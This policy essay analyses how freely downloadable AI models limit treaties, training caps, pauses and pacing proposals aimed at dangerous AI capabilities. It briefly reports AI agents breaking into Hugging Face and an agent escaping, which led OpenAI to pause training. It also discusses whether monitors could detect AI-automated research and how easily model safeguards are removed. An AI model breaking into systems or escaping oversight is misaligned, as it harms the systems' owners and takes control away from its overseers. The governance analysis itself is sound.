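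Filtering training data seems to suit biology better than hacking. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it more effective against broad areas of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. A developer who wants a good programming model can hardly remove the knowledge that hacking depends on. Z.ai also improved GLM-5.3's hacking through practice tasks, which filtering the original training text would not affect. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists testing open models against realistic tampering as an unsolved problem.

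If unfiltered models with strong biology skills are already public, later developers cannot lower the capability floor for biology by filtering their own models. Filtering can only keep new releases from raising it.

### When the same abilities do less harm

The harm a released model can do can fall even while its capability stays the same. A downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 will be as good at finding flaws in 2030 as it is today, but the software it is used against will have changed. Once defenders use a model like Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix a flaw, attackers can't exploit that flaw on updated systems. A released model's knowledge also becomes outdated because its training data stops at a certain date, although users can give it newer documents.

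This works best where defenders have stronger models than attackers and install fixes quickly, but hospitals, factories and small firms often run old software for years. Scher and colleagues accept that it may eventually be possible to secure all critical computer systems, but expect a period in which AI can attack them before defenders have finished. If so, whether a limit helps depends on whether it lasts longer than that period.

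Biology gives less reason for confidence. In the summer of 2026, many technology companies signed a letter supporting open-weight models, arguing that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei, of Anthropic, replied that the opposite seemed at least as likely. He worries that capable models could help people turn viruses into pandemic weapons quickly and with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He gives Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, as an example. Scher and colleagues also name biological weapons as a possible case in which attack is cheap and defence infeasible.

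Neither has shown that published models can already do this, and Amodei wants tests before release to settle the question. But old biological knowledge stays useful to an attacker much longer than a list of software flaws, because a software update can fix the flaws but can't make a virus harmless. Wallace and colleagues call for more investment in making society resilient to biological threats. Until society becomes more resilient, a fixed capability floor in biology would carry a nearly constant risk.

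## What could a training cap or a pause still achieve?

A training cap or a pause could still stop people from training models much stronger than today's, but it could not remove abilities that anyone can already download. Its value depends on which danger a government wants to avoid. It would come too late to keep hacking skills like GLM-5.3's from becoming public. It could still prevent superintelligence, as long as no published model can do most of the work of AI research on its own.

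The most detailed plan is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. It targets artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would make up the first Executive Council. A technical body would run the system day to day, and either country could veto its decisions.

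### What the draft treaty would ban

Under Article IV, the rules for a training run depend on its size and on whether the model existed before the treaty:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Above 10²² FLOP but within those limits | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight |

A developer seeking approval would have to show the technical body all its training code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China would have to be on site and agree in writing before the run began. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

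The draft sets a lower training limit for existing models than for new ones because it lets people run published weights but not modify them heavily. Without the lower limit, a developer could take Kimi K3, add 10²⁴ FLOP of training and get a far stronger model than one trained from scratch with the same compute. The limits apply to single runs, so a developer might still try to stack several legal runs on the same weights. Inspectors would notice this in a declared data centre but not on 16 unmonitored chips, which could complete a run of 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days.

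Article V makes the caps enforceable by moving larger clusters into declared data centres. At half their top speed, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and 100 would need 117 days, but a hidden cluster of 1,000 would need only 12 days and one of 10,000 just over one day. Under the proposed timetable, governments would start with the largest clusters, registering those of 1,000 chips by day 10, those of 100 by day 100 and the smallest only in the second year. Before day 100, the owner of an unregistered 100-chip cluster could complete about eight runs of 10²³ FLOP, so people could keep improving published models during the treaty's first months.

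### Why the cap is lower than existing models

DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ in total, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10²⁴. All three are above the cap, and anyone can download them. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 such models by mid-2025.

Other treaties have set limits below what the parties already had. The 1991 START treaty made the United States and the Soviet Union phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads each. The AI treaty would leave existing models in use and limit only new ones, so a cap below the level of existing models can seem pointless at first.

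Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit training computation instead. They set the cap below the level at which they expected danger in 2025, to allow for better training methods.

Developers have already used up much of that margin. If efficiency improves threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, matching V3 now takes about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of the cap, and matching gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴. By this rough arithmetic, which is not in the draft, a new model trained just under the cap today would beat V3 and come close to gpt-oss-120b.

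A company that can train new models only up to roughly the level of gpt-oss-120b can't raise the capability floor by training from scratch, because much better models are already available for download. It would have to improve existing models, where the lower limit applies. The cap is therefore useful even though it lies below the floor, because it blocks the most powerful way of raising the floor. It only partly restricts methods that take less compute, such as post-training and distillation.

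A higher cap would lose much of this effect. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed earlier proposals and found thresholds for regulation from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, the highest from the campaign group PauseAI. If governments banned only training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, companies could legally use about thirty times the computation now needed to match V3, and could probably keep publishing stronger models for some time.

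Any fixed cap also needs regular revision. Some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed call for a yearly meeting, others for a review every couple of months. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that regulators run a broad set of tests and lower the cap whenever a model reaches a known score with less computation than before. Open-weight models would suit this well, since any government can test them, but their developers would have to disclose how much computation they used.

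### Why the authors accept the models already published

Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not "obviously seem capable enough" to help much in creating superintelligence. In August 2026, Barnett still considered existing systems acceptable. On this view, a published model can be a nuisance or help criminals without threatening the treaty's purpose.

Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model covers any model that could directly cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified into either kind. So a published model falls outside this definition only if it would still be safe after the best post-training that people could give it, including on unmonitored chips. Few tests of published models include the best available post-training.

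### Limits on research

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects progress to continue under any cap that limits only computation, and Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Under Article VIII of the draft treaty, governments would restrict research on more efficient training of general-purpose models, training across many sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

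Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps in efficiency as well as the steady threefold gain. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A jump of that size could make the cap too loose before anyone could revise it.

Governments would enforce the ban by monitoring AI researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only a few hundred are essential to frontier work. Inspectors could interview former AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. This is feasible because so few people have the skills, and it would become much less effective if a published model had them too.

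### A published model that can do AI research

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would not be enough if an AI could substantially automate AI development. The plan would then need to cover inference as well as training, because such an AI could find more efficient algorithms and make up for the limits on hardware. Barnett adds that rules aimed at human researchers would be far less effective.

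The failure could happen without any illegal training run. Someone would use a published model to find better training methods, then train a new model under the cap with them. If the new model was better at research than the old one, they could repeat the process. The research itself would break Article VIII, but inspectors would have few ways to notice, since no researcher would have changed jobs and no large cluster would have gone missing.

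Checks on chips would not help much either. Under Article VII, inspectors could connect declared chips with slow cables, leaving them usable for inference but not for training, which requires chips to exchange far more data. (This difference is less clear for reinforcement learning, which can spend most of its computation generating answers.) But a model working out a better algorithm is doing inference, which the treaty permits. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work.

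How much this matters depends on how much computation AI research needs. A model that had to run thousands of experiments to find one useful improvement would need a monitored data centre, but one that could make progress mainly by reasoning and small tests might need only 16 chips. Whether the draft treaty would still work after someone published a model with strong research skills depends on which is true, and no experiment has settled that.

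### How good are open models at AI research?

In 2026, open models could do useful parts of the work of improving AI systems, sometimes nearly as well as closed ones. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes ReASearch, an agent that looks for better instructions, programs and machine-learning workflows for other AI systems. Running on either of two open models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, it wrote instructions for maths and question-answering tasks about as well as it did on Claude Sonnet 4.6. At improving machine-learning workflows, the open models did slightly worse than Claude and GPT models, but their results were still clearly better than the starting point.

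In a harder test, ReASearch had to improve the instructions given to gpt-oss-120b for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that a model does by typing commands into a computer. GLM-5 raised the score from near zero to about 15%, and Kimi K2.5 raised it to about 8%. Those scores are still low, but they show that one open model can make another more useful without changing its weights. The draft treaty's definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes prompting, so a training cap would not restrict this kind of improvement.

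Larger engineering jobs seem to be harder for open models. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on hacking, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on the agency's own software-engineering test, which developers could not have trained on. Since AI research consists largely of writing and debugging software, hacking scores probably overstate how close open models are to automating it.

Testing a model only once per task can also mislead. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compares seven models on 36 AI research tasks, giving each model three attempts per task and recording both the average and the best result. The best result matters more for the capability floor, because someone with the weights can keep trying for as long as chips are available.

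In September 2026, one advocate of a pause judged that GPT-6, a closed model, could not fully automate AI research but would greatly speed up progress toward doing so. If open models trail by the usual four to ten months, one will match GPT-6 around the first half of 2027. MIRI's judgement that published models are tolerable may therefore need rechecking every few months, and it could become false between reviews.

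### A pause that safety tests trigger

Scholefield and colleagues propose a different arrangement, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It would allow training above a computation threshold but place the developer under close supervision. Government safety institutes would set the threshold and examine models during development, with access to their inner workings. If an institute found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, through misuse or loss of human control, the state would have to ensure that the model's development paused. Outside auditors would also check the developer's security and management.

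Pausing a closed model would protect very little if a published model of similar strength had already reached the level the institutes judge unacceptable. The capability floor must therefore stay below that level, but none of the treaty's listed provisions deals with weights that are already public.

The treaty pauses development only of a model that fails its test. Other developers could continue until their own models failed, so open models could become almost as capable as the test allows. This would give up most of the range of capabilities that the MIRI cap would keep out of open models, but it would burden companies much less. It would still keep out the most dangerous capabilities, provided that the institutes tested every strong open model before its developer published the weights.

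Testing in time would be difficult. An institute may be able to examine only models developed in its own country, so Washington would have to trust a Chinese institute's results on models like Kimi K3.1 Pro. The threshold would also have to count post-training, because Z.ai achieved GLM-5.3's jump in hacking ability through post-training alone. Scholefield and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether a threshold should count it.

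The evidence may not support a clear decision either. Scholefield and colleagues describe researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous skills is probably safe in that respect, but that passing does not prove a model is dangerous. A model might answer biology questions well, for instance, without being able to help a novice build a weapon. Righetti suggests tests that would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Such a trial could use up most of the lag, so institutes would have to start well before frontier models reached the suspected danger.

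Others want developers to prove that a model is safe before they may continue. A slow trial would then no longer delay the pause, because the pause would last until developers had that proof. The rule would also stop many harmless models, since nobody yet knows how to test for every danger.

### Breakout time

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to react if it broke the agreement. In AI, breakout time is how long a party that breaks a limit would need to reach a dangerous capability. The September proposal would use breakout time to define a pause. Governments would judge a permitted model by how quickly a skilled, well-funded team could get from it to a dangerous one, rather than by whether it was dangerous in itself.

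The proposal aims for a breakout time of at least two to three years. It counts two abilities as dangerous: fully automating AI research and enabling biological weapons attacks. Estimates of AI progress are so uncertain that a planned three years might turn out to be one, which the proposal treats as the minimum for slow-moving institutions. To reach the target, it calls for destroying the weights of the strongest closed models, including GPT-6.

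The capability floor limits what this could achieve. Call the dangerous level D, the floor O and the violator's pace of progress r. Even if governments destroyed every stronger model, a violator could start from the best published one, so the longest breakout time a treaty could secure is

(D − O) ÷ r

On Epoch AI's general index, the frontier rises about 14 points a year and open models trail it by about 8 points. The proposal puts fully automated AI research one to two years away at the current pace, so D would be roughly 14 to 28 points above the frontier, or 22 to 36 above the floor. A violator who could match the industry's pace would need about 1.6 to 2.6 years to reach D from the floor, compared with one to two years from the frontier.

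Destroying the closed models would therefore add about seven months. The total would reach two years only if the frontier is now at least 17 months from danger. These figures are only illustrative, because a general index may be a poor measure of research ability and progress may speed up as AI does more of the research.

A secret project would have fewer chips than the whole industry and move more slowly. At half the industry's pace, its breakout time from the floor would be 3.1 to 5.1 years. Limits on chips are therefore valuable even when the floor is high. Under the September proposal, if someone published a model above the permitted level, governments would compensate by reducing the number of chips that any one organisation could hold. In the formula, if the floor rises enough to shrink D − O by a quarter, a violator's pace must also fall by a quarter to keep the breakout time the same.

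A government that broke the treaty openly could train a model much faster than a secret project could. With 100,000 H100s in a declared data centre, it could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours and 10²⁶ in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips under inspection and rely on the threat of sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres, although they acknowledge that keeping the chips may make breakout time too short. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could extend it to a decade or more, but people would lose the benefits of existing AI.

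Released models also affect what the rules for leaving a treaty should be. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice and have the departing country give up or disable its large clusters. Finke recommends only four months, so that members could leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider building a data centre for a training run at the treaty's limit. The fastest builders have needed about four months for a frontier facility. But an outsider could improve a strong published model in a smaller, existing data centre, which might give members less warning than Finke assumes.

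The requirements for the floor in the following table are inferences from the three plans, whose authors do not state them in this form:

| Plan | What triggers the limit | The floor must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | The size of a training run | The ability to automate most AI research |
| Conditional treaty by Scholefield and colleagues | A finding of unacceptable risk | The level the institutes judge unacceptable |
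| Pause based on breakout time | The estimated time to a dangerous model | A level two to three years short of danger |

The breakout-time plan is the most demanding, because under it a published model can be harmless and still too close to being dangerous. The two treaties would allow such a model, though the MIRI treaty relies on its limits on chips and post-training to keep anyone from making it dangerous.

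### Incentives to sign

Released open-weight models make a pause easier to accept for the countries that join it. Barnett expects restraint to become politically harder as companies, armies and individuals come to depend on AI, and would let them keep using existing systems to reduce that difficulty. So the more capable the released models are, the less a country gives up by pausing. A hospital that runs Kimi K3 today could keep running it throughout the pause, whatever happened to Moonshot or to the closed companies.

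Released open-weight models make cheating more attractive. A government that trained in secret would start from a strong published model and would need fewer chips and less time to get ahead. The stronger the published models, the more its rivals would want proof that it was not cheating, which would increase the need for inspections, the part of a treaty that governments like least. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues already allows up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. Barnett warns that major powers may refuse inspections of military data centres, although the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks of nuclear sites under START.

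Finke puts the American lead at about seven months and thinks the incentives to sign may depend heavily on its size. If both countries paused training today, China would accept a permanent but fairly small disadvantage, while the United States would give up the chance to extend its lead. A larger gap would make the pause more comfortable for Washington and less so for Beijing. Chinese open-weight releases probably help here, because they show American negotiators that the lead they would be freezing is short.

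Countries without leading AI companies have less to lose from a pause, because they can download models almost as good as the best. But Scholefield and colleagues report that several experts want to attract such countries by sharing the benefits of AI, and open weights already provide many of those benefits for free. Access to chips would be a stronger incentive, because a downloaded model is of little use to a government that can't get the hardware to run it. Under the draft treaty, members would by default refuse to sell AI chips to countries that didn't join.

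Before a ban, companies may rush to publish their models and, as Barnett warns, states may stockpile unmonitored chips. A future violator would then have a strong starting model and the chips to improve it. Finke sees a similar problem near the end of a fixed-term agreement, when developers who expect it to lapse would prepare for a burst of training.

### Has the spread of open models made a pause futile?

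Someone could argue that a cap would come too late, because strong models and the methods for improving them have already spread so far that it would restrain only the companies that obey the law.

A training cap can't undo the capabilities that published models already have, but it could still limit the development of new ones. A criminal group with GLM-5.3 can attack old software, but it can't train a model far above the frontier on 16 chips, and the clusters large enough to do so are still easy to find. A pause would be completely futile only if a published model could take its user most of the way to superintelligence on unmonitored hardware. The available tests from 2026 don't show that any can, but they don't rule it out for the models expected in 2027.

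The spread of open models is also a reason to act sooner. If the floor keeps rising by about 14 points a year, each year of delay shortens the breakout time by one year for a violator who can match the industry's pace, and by two years for one working at half that pace. Scholefield and colleagues fear the public will wait until the evidence of danger is clear, but by the time a closed model has caused obvious harm, an open model of the same strength may be only a few months away.

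Barnett's ratings of what governments could reverse also support acting early. Barnett rates several political obstacles as reversible, including states that refuse inspections, weak enforcement and the influence of AI companies, but rates both algorithmic progress and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Governments that wait for these political obstacles to ease are therefore accepting changes they can't undo.

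The gradual route that Scher and colleagues outline has the same drawback. Their example has six stages, beginning with joint declarations and hotlines, and the ban on large training runs takes effect only in the fourth. Companies could keep publishing stronger models through the first three. Scher and colleagues do suggest one early step that would directly affect the capability floor, in which the United States and China agree on standards for open-weight models that might help people make biological or similar weapons.

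Barnett also stresses that nobody will recognize the point of no return when it comes, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many or how to tell whether a particular model could set off runaway progress by itself. Barnett concludes that governments should act early and conservatively. A sceptic could object that this argument would justify a pause in any year, whatever the evidence. The objection is fair against a ban on training, which would sacrifice a great deal if the danger turned out to be distant. It is weaker against the less drastic steps Barnett recommends for now, such as tracking chips and requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities, which would keep a later pause possible.

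## What becomes of limits on capability and deployment?

A capability threshold has its full effect only if negotiators set it above what published models can already do. A lower threshold mainly restricts companies that run closed models, because nobody can switch off the copies of published models that other people hold. Most proposals to slow the pace of AI would likewise slow the leading companies more than the ones catching up. Companies also have less reason to limit deployment of their own models when a free one does nearly the same.

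### A threshold for hacking

AI companies have defined capability thresholds, but no treaty has yet. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets two levels for hacking. A model is "High" if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. It is "Critical" if it can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Suppose the United States and China adopted these definitions and agreed that nobody may offer the public a model at a given level without effective safeguards.

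If the parties set the limit at OpenAI's "High" level, they would probably be too late. GLM-5.3's working attacks on Firefox seem to meet OpenAI's description of that level, although Z.ai does not use OpenAI's levels. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to keep filtering hacking requests, but a customer they refused could download GLM-5.3 instead. The agreement would still do some good if it also covered publishing, because Z.ai could not release a stronger successor and the capability floor would stay at GLM-5.3's level.

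If they chose "Critical", they would still have something to protect. GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome, so it cannot break into "many" well-defended systems.

A threshold set at the October 2026 frontier may not stay above open models for long. That month, GLM-5.3 was 11 points behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. If open models need six or seven months to match a closed score, they will reach October's best score in April or May 2027. If they instead gain about a point a month, the recent pace of the best closed models, they will reach it 11 months after GLM-5.3's release at the end of August 2026, or at the end of July 2027. The threshold would therefore have to take effect by the middle of 2027.

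### A threshold for biology

Whether published models have reached OpenAI's "High" level for biology, meaningful help to novices in creating known threats, is much harder to tell.

In August 2025 OpenAI found that gpt-oss, even after adversarial fine-tuning, was about as capable in biology as o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" capability level. The same month it released GPT-5 and treated the reasoning version as "High". OpenAI said this was a precaution, and that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

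In April 2026 the open-weight Kimi K2.6 slightly overtook GPT-5 on Epoch's general index. A model's skill in biology tends to rise with its general ability unless the developer filters the training data very thoroughly, so open models have probably reached the level of capability at which OpenAI switched on its biology safeguards. But OpenAI did so as a precaution, without having established that its model could help a novice make a pathogen, and a general index doesn't measure whether a model could do so. The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 in July but published results only on hacking.

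The wording of the threshold would therefore decide whether it still protects anything. If negotiators applied it as cautiously as OpenAI did, published models would probably exceed it already. If they required proof that novices benefit, the threshold might still be well above the floor. Before agreeing to a threshold, they would have to test the best published models with safeguards removed to know whether those models already exceed it.

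### Blocking a release

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a law that would require developers of models above a set amount of computation to let a qualified outside body test them for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei compares this system to aircraft certification.

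Authorities can reverse the release of a closed model, as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June showed. They can only block the release of an open-weight model in advance, so testing has to happen before publication and has to cover what others could turn the model into.

A trigger based on computation also misses small changes to existing models. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points to such a gap in the European Commission's guidelines. Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification is significant, but removing safeguards takes hardly any computation.

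### Proposals to slow the frontier

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

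*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as a way to slow down if that ever becomes necessary. The statement itself places no limits on anyone, and it concerns AI that automates AI research, which only a few companies are close to achieving. Whether the tools would ever apply to a developer several months behind those companies depends on who joins the international effort.

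Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each might prefer that all slow down but loses ground if it slows alone. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against new abilities. Open-weight developers limit that time, because once they publish a model with the same abilities, attackers have it too, whether or not the hardening is finished.

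### Amodei's plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Democratic governments would then try, as far as possible, to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

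By design, the limits on pace in this plan would not bind most of the developers who are catching up, because they are Chinese. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and called a pause infeasible and undesirable. He relies on export controls to hold China back. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also thinks the American lead is big enough to leave room for reasonable precautions.

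The precautions could use up much of that lead. Amodei hopes that slowing down could add a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. Suppose, for illustration, that the critical level is 14 points above today's frontier on Epoch's general index, and that 14 points is a year of progress at the usual pace. Open models are about 8 points behind the frontier, so they would be about 22 points below the critical level.

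| What developers do | Closed models reach the level after | Open models reach it after | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 12 months | 19 months | none |
| Closed companies go at half speed | 24 months | 19 months | 7 months |
| Closed companies stop completely | never | 19 months | 7 months |
| Closed companies go at half speed, open developers a quarter slower | 24 months | 25 months | 12 months |

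Unless open developers slow down too, a slowdown by the closed companies can gain at most seven months, which is how long open models need to cover the 8 points between them and the critical level. The third row is also no better than the second for the companies that slow down, because open models improve at their usual pace in both. Once open models reach the critical level, anyone can download one.

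The table is probably too pessimistic about pacing, because it assumes that open developers can keep up their speed with less to copy. If the frontier moved at half speed, open models would catch up after about 14 months, and their developers would then have to make progress on their own. *America First* makes this point about Kimi K3, which borrowed something from American models, and concludes that pacing American companies would very plausibly slow open models elsewhere. Any estimate of how much K3 owes to borrowing is a rough guess, but open developers would have to slow by only about a fifth for the closed companies to gain the full twelve months.

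### A waiting period before AI improves AI

Amodei's November essay outlines a law with five principles, one of which is a speed limit on using AI to build the next AI. Anthropic has begun to apply such a limit to itself. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

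A Chinese developer could use a published model for research the day it downloaded the weights. Suppose a closed company releases a model as soon as it finishes training, and an open model matches it four months later. If the company had to wait 90 days after training before using the model for research, its head start in automated research would shrink from four months to one. If it also held the model back for two months before release, and the open model still came four months after release, the head start would be three months.

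Pacing burdens Anthropic as well as its closed rivals, which counts against the suspicion that it is only a way for the leader to stay ahead. The suspicion is still reasonable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for restraint, and objects to letting the industry police itself. A slowdown that bound every closed company would protect Anthropic from OpenAI and Google but not from Moonshot. By Parekh's account, investors did not mind the speed limit, and Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

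### OpenAI's evolving limits

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limiting how capable AI may become, whereas Amodei's speed limit concerns how fast it improves. Companies would agree on a series of levels and pass each one only after showing that they have adequate safeguards (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

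A common ceiling is fairer to the leaders, since a company that catches up meets the same limit. But the ceiling doesn't restrict followers until they reach it. Open models could advance to the first level while the closed companies waited there, and the protected range would disappear even if everyone complied.

The next level would be harder for open developers to pass. A closed company can show that it monitors its model because every request goes through its servers, but Moonshot cannot monitor a copy of Kimi K3 on somebody else's machine. If the rule required monitoring after release, open-weight models could never go beyond the first level, and the floor would stay there. If it required only that the developer could monitor the model in its own laboratory, open models could follow closed ones to higher levels. Altman and Brockman do not say which requirement would apply, where the first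 limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

They want every frontier laboratory to commit, and argue that shared rules are needed to keep cautious companies from falling behind. OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost".

### Can a limit rest on how well a model predicts text?

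As a shared yardstick, Pachocki proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, its first long training run. Before each new fragment of text, the model gives a probability to every possible continuation. If p is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, then

loss = the average of −ln p, and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of 25% would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely fragments. Better models have lower loss and perplexity.

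Perplexity has an advantage over training FLOP as the basis for a cap. Researchers keep getting more out of each operation, so the same FLOP cap allows increasingly capable models, whereas perplexity falls whether the improvement comes from more chips or better methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment to this effect from someone at METR.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea on December 4 and published Anthropic's figures. But Kaplan (2026) pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026) gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but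 also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also objects that a company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as good. He adds that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intended. Anthropic's models practise in thousands of environments, and the company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

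The missing second stage is the serious problem for the capability floor, because open developers have made some of their largest gains there. Post-training alone produced both R1 and GLM-5.3's jump in hacking ability, and neither would have counted against a limit on pretraining loss. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Anyone with the hardware can test a published model's overall ability, even without its developer's help.

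### The marginal-risk argument

Marginal risk is the harm that releasing a model makes possible beyond what people could already do without it. If a free model already writes working attacks on Firefox, refusing to let a closed model do so prevents little harm. The refusal also denies help to defenders, as Hugging Face discovered after its break-in.

*Moonshot's Red Queen* applies this to Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview. When open models were at least six months behind, there was a good argument for restricting access for two months while defenders fixed their software. After Kimi K3, it may no longer make sense to judge safety by what a single model can do.

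K3's general ability partly supports this argument. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) reports that on 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But K3 was far behind in hacking. GLM-5.3 needed almost five months to come close to Mythos Preview, so two months of restricted access would still have given defenders a real advantage. The argument becomes strong once the lag in the relevant skill is shorter than the restriction.

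### How companies write the argument into their rules

Several companies have reserved the right to loosen their safeguards if rivals lack them. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

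Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a similar clause, which Anthropic justified by arguing that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Anthropic promised that if it used the clause, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its measures would protect society only if other developers adopted similar ones.

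These clauses make the capability floor matter to closed companies even without a treaty. Each strong open release gives them a reason to loosen the restrictions on their own models, which could raise the floor further. If Anthropic relaxed its hacking filters because a rival had released a model with hacking skills, the next open developer could distill those skills from Claude's answers. OpenAI's clause takes account of the harm from its own release but does not mention what competitors might learn from that release.

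### The American review exemption

U.S. government policy seems to have moved the same way. According to MacCarthy, the voluntary safety review of new models apparently left out open-weight ones in August 2026.

This has the order of urgency backwards, because the government can still stop a closed model after release but not an open-weight one.

One argument for an exemption is that Chinese companies have no duty to join a voluntary American review, so the delay would fall on American open models, which already trail the Chinese ones. But foreign models can sometimes be reviewed too. The British and American institutes partially tested K3 in the eleven days before Moonshot published the weights. A longer interval would allow a proper review, and Washington could make that interval a condition of selling the model in America.

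### Does restricting closed models still help?

One reply to the marginal-risk argument is that open models do not yet match the best closed ones, and they lag most on long tasks. In the simulated attack on a company network, K3 got only about 60% as far as the best American models, and GLM-5.3 failed most of Irregular's multi-stage attacks. Restricting the strongest closed models therefore still denies most people the ability to finish such attacks reliably, but only until open models catch up.

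Closed services offer stronger models, but OpenRouter and similar marketplaces sell access to open ones just as conveniently. Open models are also usually much cheaper to run, so price does not hold attackers back. Running a large open model privately takes expensive chips and some skill, and private users are also limited by capacity. Sixteen H100s cannot keep thousands of agents working at once, and renting a large cluster leaves a customer record.

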